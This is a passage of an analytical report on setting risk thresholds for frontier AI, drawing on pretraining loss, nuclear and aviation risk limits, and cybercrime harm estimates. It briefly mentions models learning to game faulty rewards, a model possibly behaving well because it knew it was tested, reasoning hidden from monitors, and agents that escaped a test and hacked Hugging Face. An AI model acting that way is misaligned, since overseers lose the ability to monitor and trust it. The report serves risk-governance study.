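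Kaplan also warns that a cap could make AI more dangerous, because developers who couldn't improve their base models would apply far more reinforcement learning to smaller ones. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic rewards. If one has a faulty reward, intense training can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. Kaplan says faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

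As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through the same later training. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. Lower scores are better. The models with stronger pretraining scored better, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The comparison does not vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which is what a cap would change. At most, the comparison supports the claim that stronger base models are easier to align.

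OpenAI has the opposite worry, because it has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects the monitors, which are also AI models, to improve at the same time. Neither company has yet shown which danger is greater. This is a problem for a standards body, because a cap on loss would reduce one danger and probably increase the other.

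Pachocki proposed "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of how capable models are after all training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

### Making the figures comparable

The losses in Kaplan's table can be misleading when compared across companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a loss of 0.279 and GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, although their capability scores are close. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313. If regulators applied Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 to Anthropic's figures without adjusting them, every model the company has released would be far past it.

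The two companies measure loss in different units and on different text. OpenAI measures it on its own code, and some text is easier to predict than other text. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can therefore compare only the shapes of the curves.

The units differ because models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each company splits text differently. In the nurse example, the total loss was 4.61 over four words. Suppose another company splits the same words into six tokens, and its model gives the phrase the same probability. The total is still 4.61, but the average drops from 1.15 to 0.77 and perplexity from 3.2 to 2.2, though the model predicts no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's figures are lower.

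Measuring loss per character easily fixes this part. The phrase has 25 characters, counting spaces, so the loss is 0.18 per character however one splits it. In reply to Davidmanheim's point, several OpenAI employees said that such adjustments were not hard and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

A fair comparison would also need the same held-out text and measuring code for every model. Ivanov's study shows how this could work, using nine datasets of web pages, code and other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and a measure of loss that does not depend on tokens. The results were much the same for web text as for code, which partly answers Ord's doubt. Single datasets agreed less well, so a standards body should use several. Ivanov published the code and offered the texts on request.

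Ivanov could do this alone because the weights were public. With a closed model, someone has to test the base model inside the company, because customers normally get only the version that has been through reinforcement learning. If the developer ran the test, it would see the text first and could train the model to do badly on it. An independent measurer would have to keep the text secret until the test and confirm that the company had supplied the right base model. To catch subtler ways of gaming the test, the measurer would also need the training records. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with staff-like access, who would be well placed to do this.

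More openness about pretraining loss would help a great deal. Developers already know their own figures, but these haven't been compared, mostly for lack of access and agreement.

### From loss to harm

Even comparable loss figures would not show how dangerous a model is. Suppose the committee from the earlier example, which wants to limit deaths from hospital cyberattacks, adopted a floor of 0.70. To justify that number, it would have to work out what a model with that loss could do after reinforcement learning, how many attackers would use it, and how many patients would die. The committee could not work out even what the model could do, since GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart at almost the same loss. O'Shei (2026) similarly argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that a perplexity score does not indicate how an AI agent will behave once it has access to other software.

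No one knows which abilities appear at which loss, either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted where abilities would fall on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki's uncertainty about the next window is also the best argument for watching loss, because capability tests can only find abilities that someone thought to test for. A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to stop and look for new abilities.

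That makes loss useful for deciding when to run further tests, much as Koessler and colleagues would use compute. It does not help decide how much harm to accept. Under Pachocki's scheme, a model can pass a limit if people can monitor it, but such a model may still help someone attack a hospital. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Loss does not measure that distance either, because OpenAI's scale has no human score.

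## Choosing how much risk is acceptable

Whatever a committee measures, it still has to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues reviewed how other industries set their limits and found that most regulators had apparently copied a figure from another industry or country. For the risk to one person, many use the same figure as HSE, one in a million per year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, however, regulators accept chances ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A committee that wanted to copy a limit for AI would find figures that differ by a factor of 100,000, so it needs to know where they came from.

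### Risks people already run

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes through trial, error and correction. If so, analysts can use accident records to infer how much risk people tolerate. Starr compared the death rates of activities such as driving and flying with estimates of their benefits in dollars. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose than from those imposed on them. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They seemed to judge other risks by comparing them with the death rate from disease.

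Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and got different results. Starr had based the cube rule partly on evidence that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for what miners would earn even in a safe job, and found that the remaining pay rose roughly in line with risk. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary ones, Starr had only four data points, one of them placed arbitrarily, and without it the power was about 6. The two fitted lines also crossed, so the ratio between them was not a steady 1,000.

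The benefits were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave at most $100. Under the cube rule, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold.

Frontier AI has no comparable record of deaths to analyse, and its benefits are changing too fast to value with confidence. Starr also assumes that society survives its errors and corrects them, so his argument is a poor guide to catastrophes. His distinction between chosen and imposed risks is probably the most useful part for the committee. A patient who dies because of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital never chose that risk, which is a reason for a strict limit.

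### Costs and benefits

In a cost-benefit analysis, a regulator compares the cost of reducing a risk with the value of the harm avoided. Economists usually use wages to calculate the value of preventing a death. According to The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*, American workers who face a one-in-100,000 risk of a fatal accident each year earn about $61 more on average. Among 100,000 such workers, one would die each year and the extra pay would total $6.1 million, so the value of preventing one death is $6.1 million.

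The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends this kind of analysis for deciding how much of society's limited resources to spend on preventing deaths. It also tells officials to find out what worries the public and why.

Suppose a developer could delay a model for a month of extra safety testing, at a cost of $50 million. At $6.1 million per death prevented, the delay is worth it if it prevents at least 8.2 expected deaths. If the catastrophe it might prevent would kill 10,000 people, the testing has to lower the chance of that catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,220. The decision therefore depends on how much a month of testing lowers the chance, and nobody knows whether that is one in a hundred or one in a million.

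The benefits of AI are also hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, using company revenue to measure the benefits. An AI developer's revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with its model. Koessler and colleagues still think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary, because perhaps no other industry offers benefits comparable to AI's.

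Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful because the method works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms can't be quantified. They mention an alternative from climate planning, robust decision making, in which analysts test each option against many possible futures. It would suit a committee that can't agree on one estimate, but it is largely untested for frontier AI.

### Britain's two nuclear lines

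HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) describes the two limits British nuclear regulators use, which have a wide region between them. Above the upper limit, a risk is intolerable. Below the lower limit, it is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not expect operators to spend more on reducing it. Between the limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth.

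HSE chose the lines by looking at risks people already ran, as Starr had done, but without Starr's formulas. The most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 per year, which became the upper line for workers. HSE set the upper line for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, roughly the average risk of dying in a traffic accident at the time. The lower line, 1 in a million, was about the risk of a fatal electric shock at home. HSE judged that a risk this small doesn't worry people or change their behaviour, provided that it brings some benefit and someone takes proper precautions. (Econlib traces the "one in a million" standard to the US Food and Drug Administration, which was looking for a number that was essentially zero.)

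The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now oversees the industry. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as the upper and lower lines for an individual's risk of death from accidents. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the lines are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year for each site. The lines have no legal force, unlike the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. But if a plant is above an upper line, the operator has to show that it can't practicably reduce the risk further in the short term and that it has a plan to reduce it later. Otherwise inspectors consider shutting the plant down.

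Of these methods, ALARP probably suits frontier AI best, because much of it doesn't require an estimate of the total risk. A regulator could list the safeguards that other developers use, ask what each would cost, and make the developer justify leaving any of them out. Developers already have most of this information and could share it. But someone still has to show that the model's risk is below the upper line. Otherwise a developer could add every affordable safeguard and still release a model that is too dangerous.

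The committee can't simply copy the individual lines either. Very few people live close enough to a nuclear plant for their risk to come near 1 in 10,000, but an AI model could expose everyone to that much risk. In a country of 70 million, the upper line would permit 7,000 deaths a year, so the committee would also need a limit on the total, or on large accidents, as ONR has.

### At least as safe as before

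A European transport rule called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", requires a new system to add no more risk than the best existing ones. Engineers building a new railway need the accident record of existing railways, but they don't have to decide how much risk is tolerable, because the public already lives with the current level of risk.

American nuclear regulators made a similar comparison between nuclear power and coal, its main competitor. They also set a goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the background risks of early death and cancer. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* notes that the absolute figures people quote for this goal are still based on American death rates from the 1980s.

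A frontier model doesn't replace any one thing, so the committee would have to pick a baseline, as it would for marginal risk. If it chose the developer's previous model, it could at least compare the two. Suppose the old model's safeguards let through 10% of harmful requests, and each request that gets through is three times as likely to end in harm with the new model. If people make the same number of attempts, the new safeguards can let through no more than 3.3% if harm is not to increase.

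The developer could estimate these figures from its own tests without knowing how many people would die, and outsiders could check them if they had the test records for both models. But passing would only show that the new model was no worse than the old one. Decades of operation provide evidence that a railway's existing risk is tolerable, but nobody knows whether the same is true of a model released six months ago. For a danger that no earlier model posed, such as escape from human control, the rule would permit no added risk, and nobody could show that a model met that standard.

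### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours looks like the result of precise measurement, but it came from three round numbers. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to the British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s:

| Step | Result per flight hour |
|---|---|
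| Severe accidents from all causes, judging by experience | 1 in 1 million |
| About 10% of them come from the aircraft's own systems | 1 in 10 million |
| Assume 100 different system failures could cause a catastrophe, and give each an equal share | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of 100 was an assumption. The regulators took the last step because it was impractical to add up every hazard on an aircraft and check the total. A separate allowance for each failure let engineers work on one at a time.

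In 1982 the FAA adopted the one-in-a-billion figure, which was derived from the accident record, though it warns that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer also can't rely on a calculation of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure does happen. The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft designed under these rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

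A committee could divide up a limit for AI in the same way. If it allowed a total risk of one in 100 million per year and ten frontier models were in use, each model would be allowed a risk of one in a billion. If each model could cause the catastrophe in ten ways, each way would be allowed one in 10 billion. Tests alone could never confirm a rate that low, and the committee would also need a reasonably complete list of the ways a model could cause the catastrophe. Engineers can draw up such a list for an aircraft because they know what each part does, but nobody can yet do this for a frontier model. Dividing the limit this way also understates the danger of shared flaws, because the same mistake could affect all ten models if their training is similar.

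### What the older regulators could see

Nuclear regulators had fewer disasters to learn from than aviation regulators, but they knew the plants' designs. Engineers trace how a fault could spread through a plant and calculate its probability from the failure rates of similar equipment elsewhere. In 1992 HSE accepted that these calculations left out some human errors, but it concluded from how the plants worked that good design could keep those errors from raising the chance of a large release more than tenfold. Nobody has a good basis for setting a similar limit on how much the factors left out of an AI risk estimate could raise the risk.

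British regulators can also see inside the plants. Operators of nuclear installations need a licence from ONR, which requires them to have a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is safe) and to review it periodically. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, for example, compares the calculated risks of a new reactor design, the UK EPR, with the regulator's numerical targets.

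For frontier AI, some of the missing inputs are in developers' files and others don't exist:

| Method | What developers hold | What nobody has |
|---|---|---|
| Risks people already run | Number of users, types of use, records of misuse | A long record of serious harm |
| Costs and benefits | Cost of safeguards and delays, revenue, patterns of use | The chance of a catastrophe, and how far a safeguard lowers it |
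| ALARP | Which safeguards they considered, and how each did in tests | A reliable way to place a model above or below the upper line |
| At least as safe | Test and misuse records for earlier models | Evidence that the earlier models were safe enough |
| Aviation's division | Known failures and near misses | A complete list of routes to catastrophe, and how far they share causes |

Full disclosure by developers would therefore help most with ALARP and comparisons between models, and much less with the methods that need a probability of catastrophe.

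### Numbers for an AI catastrophe

The best-known numerical limit comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who based it on nuclear power in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He reasoned that if society accepts a one-in-10-million chance of a meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's podcast summary, *The man who wrote the book on AI* (2025), confirms that the one-in-100-million figure is per year. Russell wants governments to set the levels, and NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world* quotes an appeal to them to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

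Russell's starting point is the same as ONR's lower line for an accident that kills 100 or more people. Russell then makes the limit 10 to 100 times stricter for extinction, which is a judgement rather than a calculation. Extinction would kill tens of millions of times as many people as an accident with 100 deaths.

A simple way to adjust for the death toll is to hold expected deaths constant, so that an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times less likely. ONR's upper line allows a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people, which comes to 0.001 expected deaths a year. A committee that especially dreaded large disasters could demand a hundredfold cut in probability for every tenfold rise in deaths. Starting from ONR's upper line, the two rules give these limits:

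| People killed | Annual limit, same expected deaths | Annual limit, extra weight on large disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 640 billion billion |

The bottom row is far stricter than Russell's proposal. With 8 billion people alive, an annual extinction risk of between one in a billion and one in 100 million amounts to 8 to 80 expected deaths a year. A thousand nuclear sites, all at ONR's upper line, would together amount to one expected death a year.

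Judged by individual risk, though, Russell's limit looks strict. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk equals the risk of extinction. HSE's broadly acceptable level of one in a million would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, and Russell's limit is 100 to 1,000 times tighter. The committee's answer will depend heavily on whether it starts from individual risk or total expected deaths. It would also have to decide whether to count the future generations who would never live, since counting them would make the limit stricter still.

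Meeting Russell's limit would not necessarily settle the matter either. At $6.1 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people come to about $49,000 trillion, so removing even a one-in-100-million annual risk would be worth about $490 million a year. Under the ALARP rule, developers might still have to pay for more safeguards. (This stretches the wage figure a long way, since a worker's pay for a small extra risk is a poor guide to the value of everyone's survival.)

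Published estimates of the danger are far above all of these limits. The interview with Russell reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 25%, and that Google's, Sundar Pichai, puts it at 10%. Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". This fits a 10% risk spread evenly over a century, or about one in 1,000 per year. If the same 10% fell within a single decade, the gap would be ten times larger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a one-in-10 risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

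News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology want companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark has not proposed a limit on that probability. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled approving the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark's own estimate for highly advanced AI is 90%.

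### False precision

Many people think that any such number is false precision. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates ranging from 99.99%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has said 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such figures is "really just making a wild guess". Compton's figure of one in three million is also too exact for the evidence behind it. Physicists who had studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere wrote in 1946 that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

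A common argument for naming a number is that refusing to name one doesn't avoid the choice. A regulator that allows a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster has accepted that risk, even if nobody wrote the figure down. Companies do the same when they release a model without stating a level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gives Google DeepMind's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework refers only to "severe harm" without defining how severe or how likely.

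Hinton's objection is right about the estimates, but it applies less to the limit. A limit of one in 100 million is a choice about how much risk society will accept, and people can make that choice without knowing how dangerous any model is. Similarly, in 1992 HSE published its limits while warning that its risk figures were "unavoidably broad estimates", and left Parliament and the public to weigh the risks of nuclear power against its benefits.

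Rough estimates can also be good enough when the estimated risk is far above the limit. Suppose the 10% estimate is 1,000 times too high. The risk would then be one in 10,000 over a century, or about one in a million per year, which is still 100 times Russell's looser limit. This would persuade someone who thinks the estimates are exaggerated, but not someone like LeCun, who thinks they are guesses, because a guess can be wrong by any factor.

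If nobody can check a limit, a developer could produce a reassuring estimate and claim to have met it. The FAA faced a similar problem with escape slides and emergency lighting. Evacuations vary so much that it could not calculate the probability of a catastrophe, so it exempted this equipment from the numerical analysis and required particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The committee could likewise publish a limit on deaths from hospital cyberattacks and require specific safeguards until the estimates improve. The safeguards would still imply some level of risk, but critics could argue that they were too weak for the published limit, and the developer would have to answer them.

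## Converting a limit on harm into a limit on test results

A committee that has chosen how much harm to accept still has to work out which test results would breach its limit. For that, it needs a model that calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each one succeeds and by the damage each success does.

### A calculation with invented figures

This example uses invented figures. Criminals launch 10,000 attacks a year on company networks in some country, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. A new AI model then draws in more attackers and makes attacks more likely to succeed.

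| | Attacks a year | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 | 1% | $2 million | $200 million |
| With AI | 12,000 | 1.5% | $2 million | $360 million |

AI adds $160 million a year. The extra attacks alone would add $40 million, and the higher success rate alone would add $100 million. The remaining $20 million comes from the extra attacks also succeeding more often.

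The committee works backwards from the limit on harm to a limit on test results. If it lets AI add no more than $100 million in harm, total harm can reach $300 million, which 12,000 attacks would cause at a success rate of 1.25%. If testers knew which score on a hacking test corresponded to a 1.25% success rate against real companies, that score would be the capability threshold.

The added harm also depends on who can use the model. If the developer sells it only to vetted customers, and attackers get 5% as much use out of it as they would from a public release, the harm drops from $160 million to $8 million. If the developer publishes the weights and attackers get twice as much use out of it, the harm rises to $320 million. Whoever sets a limit on test results therefore has to state which kind of release it applies to.

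### The $500 billion baseline

Anterola and colleagues tried this method on real cybercrime. They divide it into ten kinds, from mass phishing to attacks on national infrastructure, and use the same formula for each:

added harm = (attacks × success rate × damage, with AI) − (attacks × success rate × damage, without AI)

They then add up the ten results. Their baseline is $500 billion a year, which is the estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) of what cybercrime would cost without AI. The estimate has three parts.

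Losses to organisations account for about $200 billion. In a British government survey, 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% had a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That comes to $726 for each business in the survey. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this figure to allow for lesser incidents, and they call that multiplier a subjective judgement. They then multiplied by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to go from Britain to the world.

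Another $200 billion is for losses to individuals, estimated from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans. The survey covered only six types of crime, so Lukosiute and colleagues scaled the result up. Their formula assumes that these six types make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, which was the share in 2019, but they put the 2024 share at 14%. Using 14% would raise the $200 billion to about $440 billion. The last $100 billion is for spending on defence, which they assume is half of all cybersecurity spending because they don't know the real split.

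These choices help explain the tenfold range around the total. For comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024.

Any plausible limit on harm is small compared with the baseline. If AI raised cybercrime losses by 0.2%, it would add $1 billion a year. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to show gradual AI-driven increases directly. A committee that set a limit of $1 billion therefore could not tell from the next year's losses whether a model had stayed within it.

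### What a test result changes

For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues take the success rate from a practice range, a simulated company network where an AI agent has to carry out a 32-step attack. No model completed the attack before April 2026. That month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed it in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic gave some users access to Claude Mythos Preview, which completed it in 6 of 10.

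Anterola and colleagues treat a result of 6 out of 10 as a 60% chance that an AI-assisted attack on a large company succeeds. They assume 50,000 ransomware attacks a year on such companies without AI, 10% more with it, and $4 million of damage from each success. The added harm is 5,000 × 60% × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten kinds of attack, a public release of Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year.

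They compare this with a reference level of $1 billion a year. (They borrow the figure from California's law, where it applies to a single incident.) The test result turns out to make little difference:

| Runs completed | Added harm a year from a public release |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 | $55.9 billion |
| 6 of 10 | $67.9 billion |

Even a model that never completed the attack would be assigned $49.9 billion in harm, about fifty times the $1 billion limit. Almost all of that harm comes from high-volume crime such as phishing, email scams and ransomware against small firms, which the range doesn't test. With these figures, no score on the range is low enough to meet the limit, so the committee can't use the limit to set a maximum score.

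Attacks on large companies could have a separate limit on harm. On the paper's figures, AI would prompt 7,500 extra attacks of this type a year, and each successful one would cause $4 million in harm. A limit of $1 billion a year would then allow a success rate of 3.3%, or one run in 30. Ten test runs would be too few to check this, because a model with exactly that success rate would fail in all ten about 71% of the time.

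Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler limit, under which a developer must add safeguards once its model completes the full attack at all within a fixed computing budget. They argue that this marks a real change in ability and is harder to dispute than a particular percentage. They also say the limit would stand even if their dollar figures changed, so they did not derive it from a level of harm. It is a reasonable capability threshold, but the committee would not know how much harm it allows.

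The limit also has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But the lower end of the interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero whenever a model succeeds in even one run, so the requirement has no effect.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had exceeded this limit before the paper appeared in July. For later models, a committee would need to use the higher levels that Anterola and colleagues outline, which cover finding unknown software flaws and breaking into well-defended networks without human help.

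### How far the estimate moves

The $67.9 billion depends heavily on its assumptions. The last two rows below are new calculations from the paper's own inputs.

| Assumption | Added harm a year from a public release |
|---|---|
| Central estimate for Mythos Preview | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
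| Defenders' AI cancels half the added high-volume crime | $43.1 billion |
| Defenders' AI cancels all of it | $18.3 billion |
| Attacks on large companies succeed 8.4% of the time | $52.4 billion |
| Existing attackers also succeed more often | About $164 billion |

The range gives a success rate of 60%, while a second estimate of the same rate is 8.4%. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance of success at each stage of a ransomware attack on a smaller company. Anterola and colleagues multiplied these chances and got 8.4%. They leave open why the two estimates differ sevenfold.

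The last row corrects a mismatch between the formula and the figures. The formula compares all attacks with AI to all attacks without it, but the $67.9 billion counts only the extra attacks. This assumes that today's criminals would gain nothing from the model. If their success rates rose to the level assumed for the extra attacks, the total would be about 2.4 times as high. In the invented example, counting only the extra attacks would give 2,000 × 1.5% × $2 million, or $60 million, instead of $160 million.

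Every row is above $1 billion, and Anterola and colleagues are most confident about this conclusion. However, every row relies on their unsourced guess that AI would increase the number of common attacks by 10% to 20%. The conclusion is still plausible because a small rise in a very large total is enough to exceed $1 billion, but the same would be true of almost any model that criminals found useful.

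The results for restricted release are much less secure:

| Release | Attackers' use, compared with public release | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public, with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1% for low-skilled attackers, up to 9% for states | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | Near zero | Under $0.01 billion |

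To stay under $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' use to about 1.5% of what a public release would allow. Vetted access passes in the table, but the percentages are also guesses, and it would fail if the true ones were a little over three times as high. To replace these guesses, an auditor would have to measure how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often users get around the model's refusals, and how often monitoring misses misuse. The near-zero figure for in-house use covers only insider misuse, break-ins and theft of the model. It excludes incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face.

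Estimating the harm from one ability may be easier. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses past cases, a risk model and a pilot survey to estimate the damage from malicious programs that spread by themselves. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to build the powerful exploits such worms need, worms that destroy data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of additional damage a year. This estimate ties a level of harm directly to an ability, but testers would still have to find out whether a given model gives such attackers that ability.

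### Why biological risk yields no number

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but do not put numbers into it. For cybercrime, incident records give a rough idea of how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and what they cost. Almost no sophisticated biological attacks have happened in modern times, so nobody has observed these quantities for them. Specialists can estimate them but cannot check the estimates against real events.

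Existing tests are not enough to convert a limit on harm into a limit on test results. The best models already score near the maximum on some tests of written knowledge, but these tests show little about whether someone could do the practical work. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, attack plans from teams with an AI model were not significantly more viable than those from teams with only the internet.

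Anthropic has run trials that come closer to the whole process. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well as people without it, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as well, just short of the doubling that Anthropic treats as a warning sign. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the scores had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. Other researchers can't repeat the trials.

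Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future limit might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates across many scenarios. The limit would apply if the model at least doubled the overall chance of success in a tenth of the scenarios and helped with the stages that depend on materials and practical skill.

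That last condition may be too strict. The formula multiplies the chances of success at each stage, so doubling the chance at any stage doubles the overall chance. Suppose a group has a 40% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of completing the practical work. If AI raises the 40% to 80%, the overall chance rises from 0.4% to 0.8%, but the limit would not apply.

### Measuring the pace of AI research instead

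Automated AI research could make many dangers worse, but it doesn't lead to any one harm by a known route. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose limiting the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm. A model would exceed this limit if it sped up AI progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

They based this on the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's refers to a doubled rate, which Anterola and colleagues take to mean over a year. If "several months" means three, both thresholds put the company 12 months ahead of the trend. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double speed produces 24.

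Anterola and colleagues then checked Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Period | Rise in score | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the trend) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 |

Progress was 2.66 times as fast as the trend, so Mythos Preview did not cross the fivefold limit. It would have had to gain about 30 points in that time to do so. But 2.66 is well above the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, and a year at that pace would have put the company further ahead of the trend than either threshold requires. A committee that adopted the fivefold rule would miss a slower but longer acceleration.

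Outsiders can do this calculation from published scores and release dates, which is a large advantage over the cyber estimate. But they can't use it to tell whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computing power. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, unless an auditor knew when the model was ready. Because the rule isn't tied to an amount of harm, the committee would have to justify the number five in some other way.

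### Bayesian networks

The cyber estimate uses a single figure for each input, although most of the inputs are very uncertain. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables affect which others. Each variable has several possible states, and each state has a probability. When new evidence changes one probability, software recalculates the rest.

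Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing. Its variables include how well AI writes and how well email filters work, and the final one is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked links in AI-generated personalised emails, about the same as for emails by human experts. For ordinary phishing emails, the figure was 12%.

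Suppose analysts estimate a 20% chance that a new model can write at the expert level. (This figure and the test's pass rates below are invented.) With click rates of 54% for expert-level models and 12% for weaker ones, the expected click rate is 0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 12%, or about 20%. The model then passes a test that 90% of expert-level models and 10% of weaker ones pass. The chance that it writes at the expert level rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, and the expected click rate rises to 41%.

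Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones affect the result most. This would show, for example, that the practice range has little effect on the $67.9 billion.

Jackson and colleagues don't fill in their network or propose a number. They found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, so nobody could yet supply the 90% and 10% in the example with confidence.

Murray and colleagues had already gone further and built networks for nine kinds of cyberattack. For ransomware against small companies, they asked nine security experts to estimate each input assuming that AI could solve a given test task, then progressively harder ones. Each expert made 50 estimates. These estimates provide the link between test scores and harm that the committee needs, but the experts disagreed widely, especially about quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert gave the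 same estimate of one input for every task linked to it, as if the test result made no difference.

To cover the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts. For the one kind that people had also assessed, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

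A network is better than a single multiplication at showing uncertainty and taking in new evidence, but it needs more inputs and is harder for outsiders to check. For a first limit, the committee would probably do better with the multiplication and a published range for each input, so that critics could recalculate the limit themselves.

### Who has the inputs

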